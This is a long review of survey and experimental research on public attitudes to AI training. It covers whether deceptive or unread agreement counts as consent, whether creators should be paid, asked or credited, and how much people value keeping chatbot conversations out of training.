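Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. The legal theorist Heidi Hurd writes that it "turns a trespass into a dinner party". On the standard view in law and philosophy, consent is valid only if the person gives it knowingly, competently and freely, so a lie about something that matters to the decision makes it invalid.

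In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers (2020) found that most Americans disagree. Participants read short stories in which one person lies about something they know is a deal breaker for another person, who then says yes. In one story, Marvin, a patient, would refuse ankle surgery if he had to pay for it himself, and his doctor falsely tells him that his insurance will cover it. Participants rated how far the deceived person had consented, from 0 to 100.

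| The lie | Average consent rating |
|---|---|
| Police lie about what they are searching a flat for | 82 |
| A man tells a woman who refuses to sleep with married men that he is single | 77 |
| A seller tells buyers that a house has no termites | 73 |
| An investigator lies to a participant about the purpose of a study | 73 |
| A surgeon tells a patient that insurance will cover an operation | 67 |

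Most of the samples were small groups of paid online workers, but Sommers repeated these five stories with a nationally representative sample of 252 people. Most of these people also saw the deceived person as consenting, and their ratings didn't differ significantly between stories.

Participants disapproved of the lies. They rated the married man's behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness and the man himself 13 for likeability, but they didn't think his lie cancelled the woman's consent.

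Two further studies by Sommers suggest that participants didn't use "consent" to mean only saying yes. People thought that a surgeon who tricked a patient into agreeing deserved less punishment than one who operated with no agreement at all, so they gave some moral weight to agreement even when it was obtained by deception. They also reacted differently when someone used threats or intoxicants to get a yes than when they used deception, which suggests that the method mattered to them as well as the yes itself.

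Sommers found that people are more likely to think a lie undermines consent when it is about the nature of an activity than when it is about something incidental to it. These judgments resemble an old legal distinction between the two kinds of lie. In a follow-up paper, *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023), Sommers looked for a way to identify what people see as the essence of an activity without asking them about consent. One linguistic test of how people describe actions predicted their judgments of consent, and another did not.

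The investigator's lie is the closest of these cases to AI training. The health studies found that purpose strongly affects whether people want to share their data, yet most of Sommers's participants thought that someone deceived about a study's purpose had still consented. These findings are compatible because people can care a lot about a fact without thinking that a lie about it invalidates an agreement. With a chatbot, people's judgments about consent may depend largely on whether they see training as part of what they agreed to do or as something incidental that happens afterwards.

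### Clicking "agree" without reading

People who accept a chatbot's terms are more likely to have left them unread than to have been told a direct lie. *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* (Demaree-Cotton and Sommers, 2022) studied thoughtless agreement, though not to terms of service. It compared three versions of a person who says yes to surgery, sex or a police search: a capable adult who thinks the decision through, an equally capable adult who agrees without any thought, and a person who isn't capable of thinking it through.

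On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the validity of consent at 6.0 for the careful adult, 6.4 for the thoughtless one and 4.8 for the person who lacked the capacity. They rated yes as more likely to be the right choice for the careful adult (5.1) than for the thoughtless one (4.2), but they didn't think that a poor decision made the consent less valid.

A second experiment tested more specific failings. Marvin, again considering ankle surgery, gave in to an impulse, peer pressure or a superstition, or agreed without crucial information that was available to him. This time the story made clear that surgery was wrong for him. Across the four failings, consent ratings averaged 5.9 when he was capable of deciding properly but didn't, and 6.2 when he did. The difference was too small to distinguish from zero, but Demaree-Cotton and Sommers call the evidence for no difference weak. They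 excluded 216 of the 600 people they recruited, mostly or entirely for failing attention checks, so the results come from fairly careful readers.

Like the uninformed Marvin, someone who clicks "agree" without reading is a capable adult who could have found out more and didn't. If the results carry over, most people would say she consented to whatever was in the terms, including training on her conversations. Many of the same people might still say the company was wrong to train on those conversations.

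These answers are compatible because they concern different things. Whether she consented depends on her decision, but whether the company acted well also depends on how it got her agreement and what it did next. An able adult can make a binding choice even if the company behaved badly by hiding an important term on page 30. Surveys of the same public can therefore get seemingly opposite results by asking different questions. A poll asking whether users "agreed" to AI training might find that most people think they did, and a company could quote that result. A poll asking whether the training is fair might find that most people think it isn't, as the Australian privacy survey did.

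The comparison needs care because Marvin's doctor asked him about one operation and explained that it carried risks, whereas terms of service cover many subjects at once. Marvin could also have found out what he needed to know, which isn't always possible with uses of data. Gupta and colleagues point out that nobody can foresee all future uses of data when it is collected, and that companies can change their privacy policies without notifying customers. A user who accepted a chatbot's terms in 2022 could not have read about a use the company thought of in 2025, so we can't infer what people would think of that user from their judgments about people who ignore available information.

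It can also be very easy to get people to agree. The Scholars Strategy Network (SSN) reports that in laboratory experiments by Sommers and Vanessa Bohns, almost everyone handed over their phone for a search when asked, but far fewer people in a separate sample thought such a search was reasonable. People may agree on the spot to avoid an awkward refusal, so their agreement is weak evidence that they find the request acceptable.

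Some AI researchers set a much higher standard for consent than the public seems to. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, and described participation in AI as three steps. People must first be informed, then be able to agree or refuse, and finally have some say over what happens. Each step requires the one before it, so uninformed consent doesn't count as consent. Ajmani and colleagues argue that broad agreements such as terms of service can't meet this standard. The experiments don't prove them wrong because, as Sommers notes, surveys of what people think consent is can't settle what is morally right or what the law should be. But a campaigner who tells the public that unread terms are "not consent" may be using the word differently from much of the audience. More people would probably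 agree that the company behaved unfairly.

By the public's own standards, a lack of choice may undermine consent more than a lack of knowledge does. Sommers's participants thought threats undermined consent more than lies did, which fits the Australians' complaint that requests for consent seldom feel like a real choice. Milder pressure seems to matter less, since giving in to peer pressure barely affected judgments of Marvin's consent. Being shut out of a service that someone needs for work or school is probably worse than peer pressure but milder than a threat. If people see it as closer to a threat, explaining the training more clearly would not make the agreement valid in their eyes.

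## Do people think creators should be paid or credited?

Most people polled think AI companies should pay for the creative work they train on, and most object to companies using it without approval. Pollsters have asked less about credit. In one large survey, nearly all writers wanted payment, permission and credit. Visual artists disagree among themselves about payment, and some creators would rather not have their names attached to an AI model.

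A developer can meet one of these demands and ignore the others. Under India's proposed licence, owners would receive payment but could not refuse the use of their work. Creators who release work under the Creative Commons Attribution licence let anyone use it, even for profit, as long as the user names them. A novelist who sells training rights has given permission and been paid, but may never be credited in the model's output.

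### Polls on payment and permission

The largest recent poll is about music. In October 2025, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people aged 18 to 65 online in the United States, Canada, Brazil, Japan and four European countries, with quotas to match each population. Deezer (2025), the streaming company that paid for the survey, reports that 65% thought AI companies shouldn't be allowed to train music-making models on copyrighted material, and that 73% called it unethical to generate new music from copyrighted material without clear approval from the original artist.

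Taken literally, the answer that 65% gave would rule out even training that artists have licensed. But at least 8% of respondents must have called unapproved use unethical without wanting a ban, and some of them would presumably accept training if the artist agreed.

Ipsos first asked participants to tell AI songs from a real one, and 97% failed. Not being able to tell made 52% uncomfortable, so many people probably answered the remaining questions just after learning that AI music had fooled them. Deezer also announced that people want musicians paid when their work trains AI, but it published no result on that. The closest result it published is that 69% wanted lower payouts for fully AI-generated songs than for human-made ones, which concerns how streaming services divide their money.

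British pollsters have asked about payment more directly. In an undated poll by WeThink, 58% said AI companies should not be allowed to train on copyrighted material without paying the creators. A YouGov poll for an academic publisher found 67% in favour of making companies pay and 9% against, according to InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results*. However, a poll for a technology trade association found that voters favoured rules that enable training in the UK (Advanced Television's *Research* (2026)). People who would accept a fee and people who want the right to refuse would both object to unpaid use, so questions about unpaid use can't distinguish between them.

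### The Australian findings

The Minderoo Foundation (2026), an Australian charity that wants enforceable rules for AI, commissioned the January 2026 Talbot Mills survey. In it, 72% of Australians were concerned about copyright issues stemming from AI training, and 74% about AI content replacing the work of musicians and artists. Both concerns ranked fairly low on a list of 17. Misinformation and criminal misuse topped the list at 84%, and even the lowest item, inequality, reached 66%. Since each item concerned most respondents, the 72% is weak evidence of how much copyright matters to them.

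People can also be concerned about copyright without supporting payment. In *Consolidated findings*, Talbot Mills describes "majority support for a fair deal" for creators, but its evidence on payment comes from six online focus groups held in May 2026, with 34 participants in all. Most participants wanted AI companies to pay licence fees because the companies profit from the work. One man compared paying the fees to buying a book.

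All six groups liked a hypothetical scheme modelled on radio, in which companies would pay a capped fee for artists to share. Participants saw this as a compromise that would pay creators and keep Australia attractive to investors. In June, other groups also thought the companies should pay, rather than taxpayers or users, though some accepted that subscribers might pay part of the cost. These groups were less sure how payment would work. One participant pointed out that a model draws on hundreds of thousands of sources and asked whether each creator would get "like, one cent".

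Australian ministers have promised creators more than a capped fee. In October 2025 the government decided not to weaken copyright for AI training, which the licensing body Copyright Agency (2025) welcomed. In July 2026 the prime minister said no company should train on Australian books, music, art or news without the artist's control, including control of the price, and called anything less theft (Copyright Agency (2026)). A capped fee wouldn't give artists that control, because they couldn't charge more than the cap. The focus groups seem to have cared more about getting creators some money than about letting them set the terms, but 34 people can't show how many Australians share that preference.

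### Credit

The best poll on credit is now old: Pew Research Center surveyed 10,133 US adults in February 2024. *Many Americans think generative AI programs should credit the sources* reports that 54% said programs like ChatGPT need to credit the sources they rely on for their responses, 14% said they don't, and about a third were unsure. When Pew asked about seven specific kinds of content, support for credit reached as much as 75%.

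The question was about the sources behind an answer, which is closer to citation than to crediting everyone whose work trained the model. A chatbot that looks up a news article can name it, but a developer usually can't tell which of the billions of items in the training data shaped a particular sentence. Many of the 54% may have wanted to check where an answer came from and given little thought to crediting creators.

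In these polls, no member of the public answered questions about all three of payment, permission and credit. The percentages come from different countries, years and question wordings, so they can't show which demand the public cares about most.

### What writers and artists want

An older survey of 13,574 British authors did ask about all three. To accept training on their work, 96% wanted fair compensation, 91% wanted to give permission and 87% wanted appropriate credit (Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*). If the three figures have the same base, at least 74% of authors wanted all three, so the ranking is weak evidence of what they would give up. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which ran the survey, collects fees for writers and could gain from a new licence. About 81% of respondents said they would welcome collective licensing, and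 72% wanted to keep the right to opt out.

In a survey of New Zealand writers by the licensing body CLNZ, 77% wanted compensation for past training on their work, but only 55% wanted it for future training. Another 18% were unsure, and 12% said it depended on factors such as the purpose and whether they could continue to give or withhold permission. Writers can accept money for past training without agreeing to any more, but payment for future training may look like selling permission, and some of the hesitant writers may have preferred to refuse it.

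Visual artists are even more divided. *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (Lovato et al., 2024) surveyed 459 artists about AI art, and *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2025) reanalysed the answers of the 252 practising artists based in the United States. No complete list of artists exists to sample from, so the results describe these respondents, not American artists in general. The 252 included 108 painters and 49 photographers but only 6 illustrators and 11 digital artists, who may be more likely to lose commissions to image generators.

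Most of them (81%) wanted developers to disclose which art they train on, but no payment scheme had majority support. About 22% wanted no payment but also no for-profit use, and 20% would donate their work.

This doesn't show that most artists oppose payment. If the two groups don't overlap, 58% gave some other answer, and many of them may have wanted payment too, because the survey split its supporters among several forms of payment. The 22% set a condition that would exclude any company that trains for profit. Counting them as "not wanting payment" would miss that this is a stronger demand than payment.

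Artists' overall views on AI don't predict their views on payment very well. The 252 respondents held 137 different combinations of opinions on threat, usefulness, disclosure, ownership and payment. The most common combination was shared by just 18 people. They saw AI art as both a threat and a positive development, thought developers should disclose their training data and artists should own the output, and were still willing to donate their own work.

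Artists who had used AI art models were nearly three times as likely as those who hadn't to see AI as both threatening and useful (30% versus 11%). Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein suggest that experience leads to more nuanced views, but artists who already had mixed feelings may have been more willing to try the tools.

In the British government's consultation, 88% of online respondents wanted AI developers to need a licence in all cases (IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted* (2025)). Even that level of agreement did not settle what a licence should cost or how long it should last.

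### Why asking once may not be enough

Interviews give a better idea of what creators mean by permission. For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven artists and designers, six writers and seven programmers for about an hour each, recruiting them through personal contacts and the freelancing website Fiverr. The interviewees were 29 years old on average, and 12 of the 20 were employees.

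Almost all of the creators wanted developers to ask before training on their work. Nearly all also thought AI was not yet good enough to replace them, but many worried about how it might improve. One software engineer was fairly comfortable with a model learning from his code while the tools were weak, but would be "a lot more reluctant" once the tools could threaten his job prospects. A novelist who had sold her rights didn't mind training now, but worried about the day AI could write a convincing novel.

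Kyi and colleagues conclude that asking for consent only once, at the start, may harm creators later. Someone who withdraws permission can keep their work out of the next model but can't easily remove its influence from an existing one. A licence for a fixed term, or for one named model, would solve part of this problem and give creators a chance to raise their price as the technology improved.

Some employees thought their employer owned their work and didn't need to ask permission to use it. Others thought they couldn't realistically refuse, much like the Australians in the focus groups on workplace monitoring.

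Everyone wanted payment if a model trained on their work, although many employees considered their salary enough while they stayed in the job. They wanted more if the company kept using their work after they left. Payment didn't resolve every objection. Several people cared little about designs or code they had produced for an employer but didn't want any company training on their personal projects. One designer said he "would be mad" if that happened.

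They disagreed most about credit. Some wanted recognition, some thought they weren't famous enough for it to matter, and some thought it belonged to their employer. Others wanted to stay anonymous because they couldn't control what people would make with the model. The same designer feared that a far-right group might generate images from a model trained on his work, so a public list of contributors would be a liability for him. The 87% of British authors who wanted "appropriate" credit may have meant something else, such as a citation when a chatbot uses their book.

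### Misplaced credit

Darcy, Karabegovic and Mercier (2026), in *The Property in Intellectual Property*, offer an explanation for why credit matters even when nobody loses money. They argue that people's moral judgments about intellectual property mainly depend on whether credit goes to the wrong person, regardless of the law. Copying a song leaves the original intact, but if listeners praise the copier, the composer gets less praise than she deserves and the listeners misjudge them both.

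In the first experiment, 657 Americans recruited online each read about two people who passed off someone else's work as their own, and chose which one had behaved worse. The two stories were closely matched apart from one feature. If that feature made no difference, participants would choose each plagiarist about 50% of the time.

- When one plagiarist deprived the creator of more gratitude, 62% judged that person worse.
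- When one received more undeserved gratitude, the figure was 60%.
- When one stole a better piece and so seemed more skilled, it was 63%.
- When one showed the stolen work to more people, it was 72%.

These effects are modest, since around four in ten participants chose the other plagiarist in the first three comparisons. Participants also had to choose one, so the results don't show how many saw no difference. The 72% may not reflect audience size alone, because one plagiarist in the example sent the piece to six friends separately and so told six lies instead of one.

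A second experiment, with 1,355 other Americans, covered a wider range of behaviour. Each participant read one story and rated the main character's conduct from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 6 (completely acceptable). For five of the eight types of story, the table shows whether the creator agreed, earned money and got credit, and the share of participants who chose 1, 2 or 3.

| What the character did | Creator agreed? | Creator paid? | Creator credited? | Unacceptable |
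|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published a co-worker's story as his own | No | No | No | 95% |
| Published a forgotten dead author's novel as his own | No | No | No | 93% |
| Published an AI-written story as his own | Not applicable | Not applicable | No | 86% |
| Hired a ghostwriter and took the credit | Yes | Yes | No | 85% |
| Posted fan fiction and credited the original author | No | No | Yes | 4% |

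The last two rows are the most informative about payment. Most participants condemned the ghostwriter's client, even though the ghostwriter took the job willingly. Hardly anyone minded the fan-fiction writer, who had neither asked permission nor paid. In these stories, permission and payment were neither necessary nor sufficient to make an act acceptable to most participants.

The experiment doesn't show that an AI company could satisfy people by crediting its sources. The fan-fiction writer earned nothing and wrote out of love for the books, and no participant read about someone who credited an author and then made a fortune from the work. Darcy and colleagues conclude that the public tends to accept the use of other people's work if the user gives proper credit, but the experiment can't support that conclusion for commercial uses. They acknowledge not knowing how people weigh money against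 reputation.

They also extend the theory to training, without testing it. They argue that when nobody can tell who contributed what to a model, it becomes hard to share out payment and recognition in a way that feels legitimate. That may well be part of the objection, but they point out that people could object just as strongly because the company paid nothing and its model now competes with the artist. A vignette experiment could separate these explanations by using eight versions of one story, varying whether the company asks permission, pays and gives credit.

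### Who owns what a model makes

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2025), in *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, asked who people see as the author and owner of an AI-generated image. They held an online art competition with 432 US participants and offered $25 to each of the ten people with the highest-rated images. Of the participants, 95 made images with OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and judged their own, 169 made images and judged their own and then other people's, and 168 only judged other people's.

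Participants rated how strongly they agreed that each party was an author, on a scale where 0 is neutral and 3 is the strongest agreement. The artists whose work trained the model averaged 0.58, the user who wrote the prompt 0.51, the model 0.03, and the company that developed it −0.48. Participants could also choose any number of parties to hold commercial rights. More than 60% chose the user, about half chose the artists, and only 33% chose the company.

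So people seem to think artists have a stake in what a model produces, and a larger one than the developer has. This fits paying artists a continuing share of revenue better than paying them a single fee for training. But the support is lukewarm. The authorship score was not far above neutral, and about half of participants left the artists out when including them had no downside. Lima and colleagues also told everyone beforehand that such models learn from human-created images, which may have brought the artists to mind. And participants judged rights to copy or display an image, but not a right to stop a company from training.

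Self-interest affected how people rated images but not how they assigned authorship, which carried no reward. People rated their own images 1.6 to 2 points higher out of 10 than they rated other people's images or than outsiders rated the same images, depending on the comparison. These ratings decided who won the money. Participants who judged both their own and other people's images gave themselves 0.65 points less authorship than they gave other users. Lima and colleagues suggest they may have realised that authorship brings responsibility as well as benefits.

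The competition had little effect on who people thought should hold rights, with one exception related to payment. The odds of giving a right to make commercial copies to the artists whose work was used to train the AI were about half as high among people judging images they had made as among people who only judged. For example, if 50% of those who only judged supported that right, about 33% of the image-makers would. The difference was barely statistically significant and was one of many comparisons. If it is real, support for sharing revenue with artists could weaken as more people earn money from AI-generated work.

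## Do people pay for, or act on, the privacy they say they want?

People mostly don't pay for, or act on, the privacy they say they want. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 US adults who use AI assistants. More than 80% were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. Researchers use the term "privacy paradox" for this kind of gap, where people say they care about privacy but give up their data for little or nothing.

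One common explanation for why people don't protect the privacy they say they want is that they don't care very much about it. Experiments with money and studies of chatbot settings suggest that this is partly true, but also that many people don't know how companies use their chats or what they could do about it.

### The price of keeping chats out of training

Zou, who works at the company Profound, recruited the participants in June 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The sample was weighted to match American AI users by age and education, but the participants were still volunteers.

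In the survey's choice experiment, each participant chose six times between two imaginary plans for an AI assistant, and could also reject both. The plans varied at random in their monthly price, whether people review the conversations, whether the company trains on them, and whether answers contain sponsored content.

Zou assumes that each plan has a utility, or overall appeal, made up of these parts:

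U = β_review × Review + β_train × Train + β_ads × Ads + β_price × Price + ε

Review, Train and Ads equal 1 if the plan has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. Price is in dollars a month, and ε covers everything else that affects the choice. Each β measures how much its feature raises or lowers the plan's appeal. If V is the utility without ε, the chance that someone chooses plan A over plan B follows the formula that relates a reward model's scores to people's choices, with V in place of the score r.

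Willingness to pay is the most a person would give to obtain or avoid something. To find it, Zou divides a feature's coefficient by the price coefficient:

Willingness to pay to avoid training = β_train / β_price

If β_train is −0.12 and β_price is −0.04, dividing the first by the second gives $3. As a check, a $13 plan that doesn't train on conversations has a V of −0.04 × 13 = −0.52. An otherwise identical $10 plan that does train on them has a V of −0.12 − 0.04 × 10, which is also −0.52, so the formula predicts an even split. If both plans cost the same, it predicts that 53% choose the one without training.

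These coefficients are invented but close to the real results. Ruling out training raised the chance of choosing a plan by 3.1 percentage points, and each extra dollar lowered it by about 1 point.

| Feature | Worth per month | Effect on the chance of choosing the plan | Main reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | +11.6 points | 29% of choices |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | +6.7 points | 16% of choices |
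| No training on conversations | $2.97 | +3.1 points | 16% of choices |

Price was the main reason for another 38% of choices.

The $2.97 figure is an exchange rate that Zou calculated from thousands of choices, using one coefficient for everybody, and not an amount that any participant named. It could reflect a mild preference shared by most users or a strong one held by a minority. The value approached $7 among the most concerned users, which is some evidence for a strongly motivated minority. Avoiding training was also worth more when participants imagined highly sensitive tasks ($4.35) than when they imagined tasks that weren't sensitive ($2.42).

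The estimate leaves out some of the strongest objections. Zou excluded the choices in which participants rejected both plans, so rejecting two plans because both involved training had no effect on the result.

Human review was worth almost four times as much as training. Zou suggests that users are more troubled by a person, such as an employer or a contractor, reading their words than by a model learning from them. The experiment supports the general point but didn't test which readers people had in mind. Outside the experiment, people who object to training on their chats may partly be picturing an employee reading them.

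### What the chatbot itself is worth

A price for privacy is easier to judge alongside the value of the service. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked US users whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT for one month for a sum of money. Each person saw one amount, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. In March 2026, with 1,908 respondents, the median was $11.40, so half of users would give up the tools for that much or less. The mean was $124.50 because some people valued access much more, and 12% of respondents refused even $500.

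Avoiding training is therefore worth about a quarter of the median value of access, and avoiding human review is worth nearly as much as access itself. The second comparison is hard to believe, because few users have paid for better privacy. One reason for caution is that Zou's plans differed in only four ways and participants had no information on how good the models were, so they probably gave privacy more attention than someone shopping for a real subscription would.

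Another difference is that Zou estimated willingness to pay, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured willingness to accept, the least a person would take to give something up. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. If Brynjolfsson and colleagues had asked what people would pay for access, the median would probably have been lower than $11.40, and the privacy values would look even larger by comparison.

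The value people place on access is also rising quickly. The median was only about $2 or $3 in July 2025 (Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the July figure as both $2.27 and $3.39), and $0.52 in a smaller survey in December 2024. As chatbots become more useful, people give up more by leaving one whose data policy they dislike.

### What people accept for their data

Several experiments have tested willingness to accept by offering to buy people's data. They show how people behave when a sale looks real, though none concerned chatbot conversations.

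*Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (Berke, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 6,325 people downloaded their own Amazon purchase histories and then decided whether to share them. It ran from November 2022 to March 2023. Everyone received the same basic payment whether or not they shared, and some participants, chosen at random, got an extra 5, 20 or 50 cents for sharing. The researchers warned that they might publish the data, and that someone who knew a few of a person's purchases might be able to identify that person.

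Overall, 79.4% shared their data. Among people who saw only a list of the data fields, 76.5% shared when offered no bonus and 83.0% when offered 50 cents. A 5-cent bonus made no difference. Showing people every row of their data before they decided also raised sharing, and 88.8% of those who saw their data and were offered 50 cents shared it.

Two facts weaken what looks like a strong case of the privacy paradox. Everyone in the experiment had already agreed to download their purchase history for a study, so the people most opposed to sharing had probably dropped out. The data also went to university researchers, and 58% of participants approved of researchers using purchase data to understand changes in society. Only 3% thought Amazon should be free to sell their data to other companies, although another 46% would allow it if they got part of the profit. A person can consistently share their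 shopping history with a university and object to Amazon selling it. Women were more likely than men to share their data and less likely to approve of companies selling it.

Berke and colleagues also compared real and hypothetical offers by asking people who had refused to share whether they would do so for a larger, hypothetical bonus. An extra dollar would raise sharing by 22 to 24 percentage points based on the real choices, but by only 3 or 4 points based on the hypothetical answers.

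Part of that difference may come from the order of the questions. Everyone who answered the hypothetical question had just said no to a real request, and some may have said no again to stay consistent. A fairer test would ask a separate group only the hypothetical question. Even so, the result is a good reason not to use survey answers about payment to predict what people will do.

### How the question changes the price

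The prices people state also depend heavily on how researchers ask. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, asked 5,028 Facebook users how much money they would want for sharing their profile information, posts, likes, friends and followers, and survey answers with researchers and advertisers. Participants worked through a list of prices, under rules that made honest answers in their interest. The average was $63.90, counting answers above $100 as $100.

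Lin and Strulov-Shlain randomly varied the price range and the default on the form. Showing people prices from $0 to $50 instead of $50 to $100 reduced the average valuation by $16.20. The default had a smaller effect. People asked for $5.10 more when it was opt-in than when it was opt-out.

The low prices also seem to have annoyed some people. The share giving extremely high values, including those who refused to sell at any price, rose from 15.5% with the high range to 21.2% with the low one. A company that offers very little for people's data may pay most of them less but lead others to refuse to sell.

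The $63.90 average is far above the prices in *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (Alizadeh and Gilardi, 2025). In two experiments, each with 1,250 US users of X (formerly Twitter), Alizadeh and Gilardi asked people to share their X data archives. Some could only donate them, and others could sell them. In the first experiment, some sellers had a single offer from a researcher, while others could use a marketplace with many buyers.

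In Alizadeh and Gilardi's study, offering people money raised their willingness to share their data by 12 to 25 percentage points compared with asking them to donate it. Willingness was 6.8 points higher in the marketplace, where participants set a price, than with the single offer. About 64% of marketplace participants set a price within the suggested range, which was $0.25 to $2 overall.

That 64% is weak evidence that people think their data is worth less than $2. Participants saw the suggested range before they named a price. In one version, they could also sell only if their price was below a random number between $0.25 and $1, so anyone who wanted to sell had little reason to ask for more. Their choices were probably sincere, because they learned only at the end that the researchers would not collect any data, but no one handed over an archive.

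Differences in the data and buyers the studies covered could explain part of the gap between $2 and $63.90. But in the Facebook experiment, changing the suggested prices alone moved the average by $16. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of what social media data is worth to its owners, and a company paying users for training data could influence their asking prices through the design of its form.

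In Wu's *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data*, participants took a personality test and then chose whether to sell their identifiable results to another participant for real money. When the experiment highlighted that the buyer could profit by trading the data with a third party, fewer people were willing to sell, and those still willing asked for a higher price.

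Wu suggests several reasons for the effect, including people's sense that the trade is unfair and their feeling that they still own the data. Fear that more people would see the results didn't explain it. AI developers make money from models trained on users' chats, and the users usually get no share. Wu's result suggests that drawing attention to this profit could make people less willing to share their chats, even if nobody else reads them.

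### How many people change the training setting?

Most ChatGPT users can keep their chats out of training with a free setting. OpenAI and Anthropic must know how many people use such settings, since they have to exclude those chats, but neither appears to have published the number. The public evidence comes from surveys and small studies.

Many chatbot users don't know that they can opt out of having their data used to improve models. In mid-2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least once a week (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). Of these, 53.8% did not know that developers could use their data to improve a model, and another 10.5% believed that developers didn't use it. Only 14.1% knew they could opt out, and 76.5% were unsure.

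Awareness still looks low two years later. About 60% of the American users in Zou's survey didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults in June 2026, 53% didn't know or weren't sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default, and 58% were uncomfortable with it. DuckDuckGo sells a private chat service and used the results to promote it. Its questionnaire also covered alarming facts, such as courts' power to demand chat records, which may have made people more uncomfortable.

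*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) comes closest to measuring how many people actually use a training opt-out. Among participants shown one, 14% said they had used such an opt-out in earlier emotional conversations with a chatbot. The figure covers only emotional conversations, so it can't be applied to all chatbot users.

In the same study, participants shown a training opt-out were less willing to use the chatbot than those shown a way to delete their conversations. Some participants didn't fully understand the controls, and some spoke of betrayal. An opt-out may be how a person first learns that the company trains on intimate conversations. Developers that want people to confide in their chatbots therefore have a commercial reason not to draw attention to the setting.

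*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) suggests that people are more likely to use privacy controls when they can see them, though it had only ten participants. When they used a chatbot with the usual menus, none of them looked for the controls over training and memory. When a panel beside the chat displayed those controls, eight explored them and five used at least one. Being in a study about privacy may have encouraged them, and some may have changed only the memory setting.

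Other users have looked for the opt-out setting and given up or become suspicious. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) collected complaints from people who couldn't find it, partly because OpenAI had renamed it from "chat history and model training" to "improve the model for everyone". Some wondered whether they had lost access to the voice feature because they opted out.

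The rules have also changed while people were using the products. According to King and colleagues, Anthropic trained only on the chats of users who had opted in until September 2025, when it moved to an opt-out default. Anthropic did at least ask everyone. Existing users of its chatbot Claude saw the choice in a pop-up window and, after 8 October 2025, had to make a selection to keep using it (Anthropic, 2025). If Anthropic published the share of users who refused to let their chats be used for training, along with the exact screen they saw, that would be better evidence than any of these surveys.

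### Weak preferences or poor information?

People who leave training on may not know about the free setting, or they may care too little to use it. Ignorance of the setting is the better explanation, because if avoiding training is worth about $3 a month to the average user, far more people should have spent the minute it takes to turn it off. Zou's $2.97 and the sales for small sums do fit the other explanation, that people care so little about training that they would leave it on even if they knew about it and could easily turn it off.

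Zou goes further and concludes that protective behaviour depends on knowledge, not concern. In the survey, people who knew whether their assistant trained on chats had used an average of 0.34 more of the five privacy tools than people who didn't. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale went with 0.17 more. But the most and least concerned users are four points apart, which corresponds to about 0.67 tools, twice the difference for knowledge. Four in five users are already highly concerned, so concern can't explain much of the variation between them, but it could still be important.

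The direction of cause is also uncertain. Someone may act before they know about training, for example by opening the settings to delete old chats and learning about it there. The small study with the privacy panel is better evidence of cause because the researchers changed what participants saw, and participants then behaved differently.

Better information doesn't always make people more protective of their data. Berke and colleagues found that people shared more after seeing exactly what they would be giving away. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people don't know how likely a leak is. They offered 610 participants a personalised AI shopping assistant that could earn them money but might leak their data to a seller's pricing program, which would give them a worse deal. Other participants faced the same possible loss from a lottery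 instead of a leak.

When participants knew that the chance of a loss was 30%, about half used the assistant, whether the loss would come from a leak or a lottery. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, fewer people used it if the loss would come from a leak. So people measurably disliked the leak itself, beyond the money it could cost them, only when the odds were vague. Chatbot users usually face vague odds, since they can't look up the chance that someone will leak or misuse their conversations.

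### Resignation

People may also do nothing because they think it's too late or that companies will ignore their choice. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 39% had no trust at all in large AI companies to protect their data, and the Australians who feel they have no real choice about consent may also be resigned. But none of the experiments measured resignation directly.

If resignation matters, people should value protection more when they have reason to believe in it. Erlei and colleagues also offered participants a label that revealed with certainty whether a new AI system would keep their data safe. On average, they bid more for the label than it was worth in the game. This fits the idea that people will pay for a guarantee they trust, and that Zou's participants may have paid little to keep their data out of training because they doubted a company would keep its promise. But the label also protected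 participants from losing money, so some may have bid high because they miscalculated.

A better experiment would tell a random half of chatbot users about the training setting and show them the switch. An independent auditor would also confirm to some of them that the switch works. If most informed users left training on, the likely reason would be weak preferences. If many turned it off only after the auditor's confirmation, resignation would be a more plausible reason.

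### Paying for privacy and being paid to give it up

The default determines whether the relevant measure is willingness to pay for privacy or willingness to accept payment for giving it up. Under an opt-in rule, users start with their privacy and the company must persuade them to give it up. If a company trains on users' data by default and charges for a private plan, users must buy their privacy back. The same person may refuse to pay $3 for privacy and also refuse $3 to give it up. Berke and colleagues note that earlier research found people value privacy more when they already have it.

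None of these experiments measured both what users would pay to keep their chats out of AI training and what they would accept to allow it. Tran and colleagues' question about a $200 chatbot subscription came close, but it offered a service instead of cash, and Wu argues that offering something other than money for data biases the results. A low willingness to pay for privacy is therefore poor evidence that users would sell their chats cheaply.

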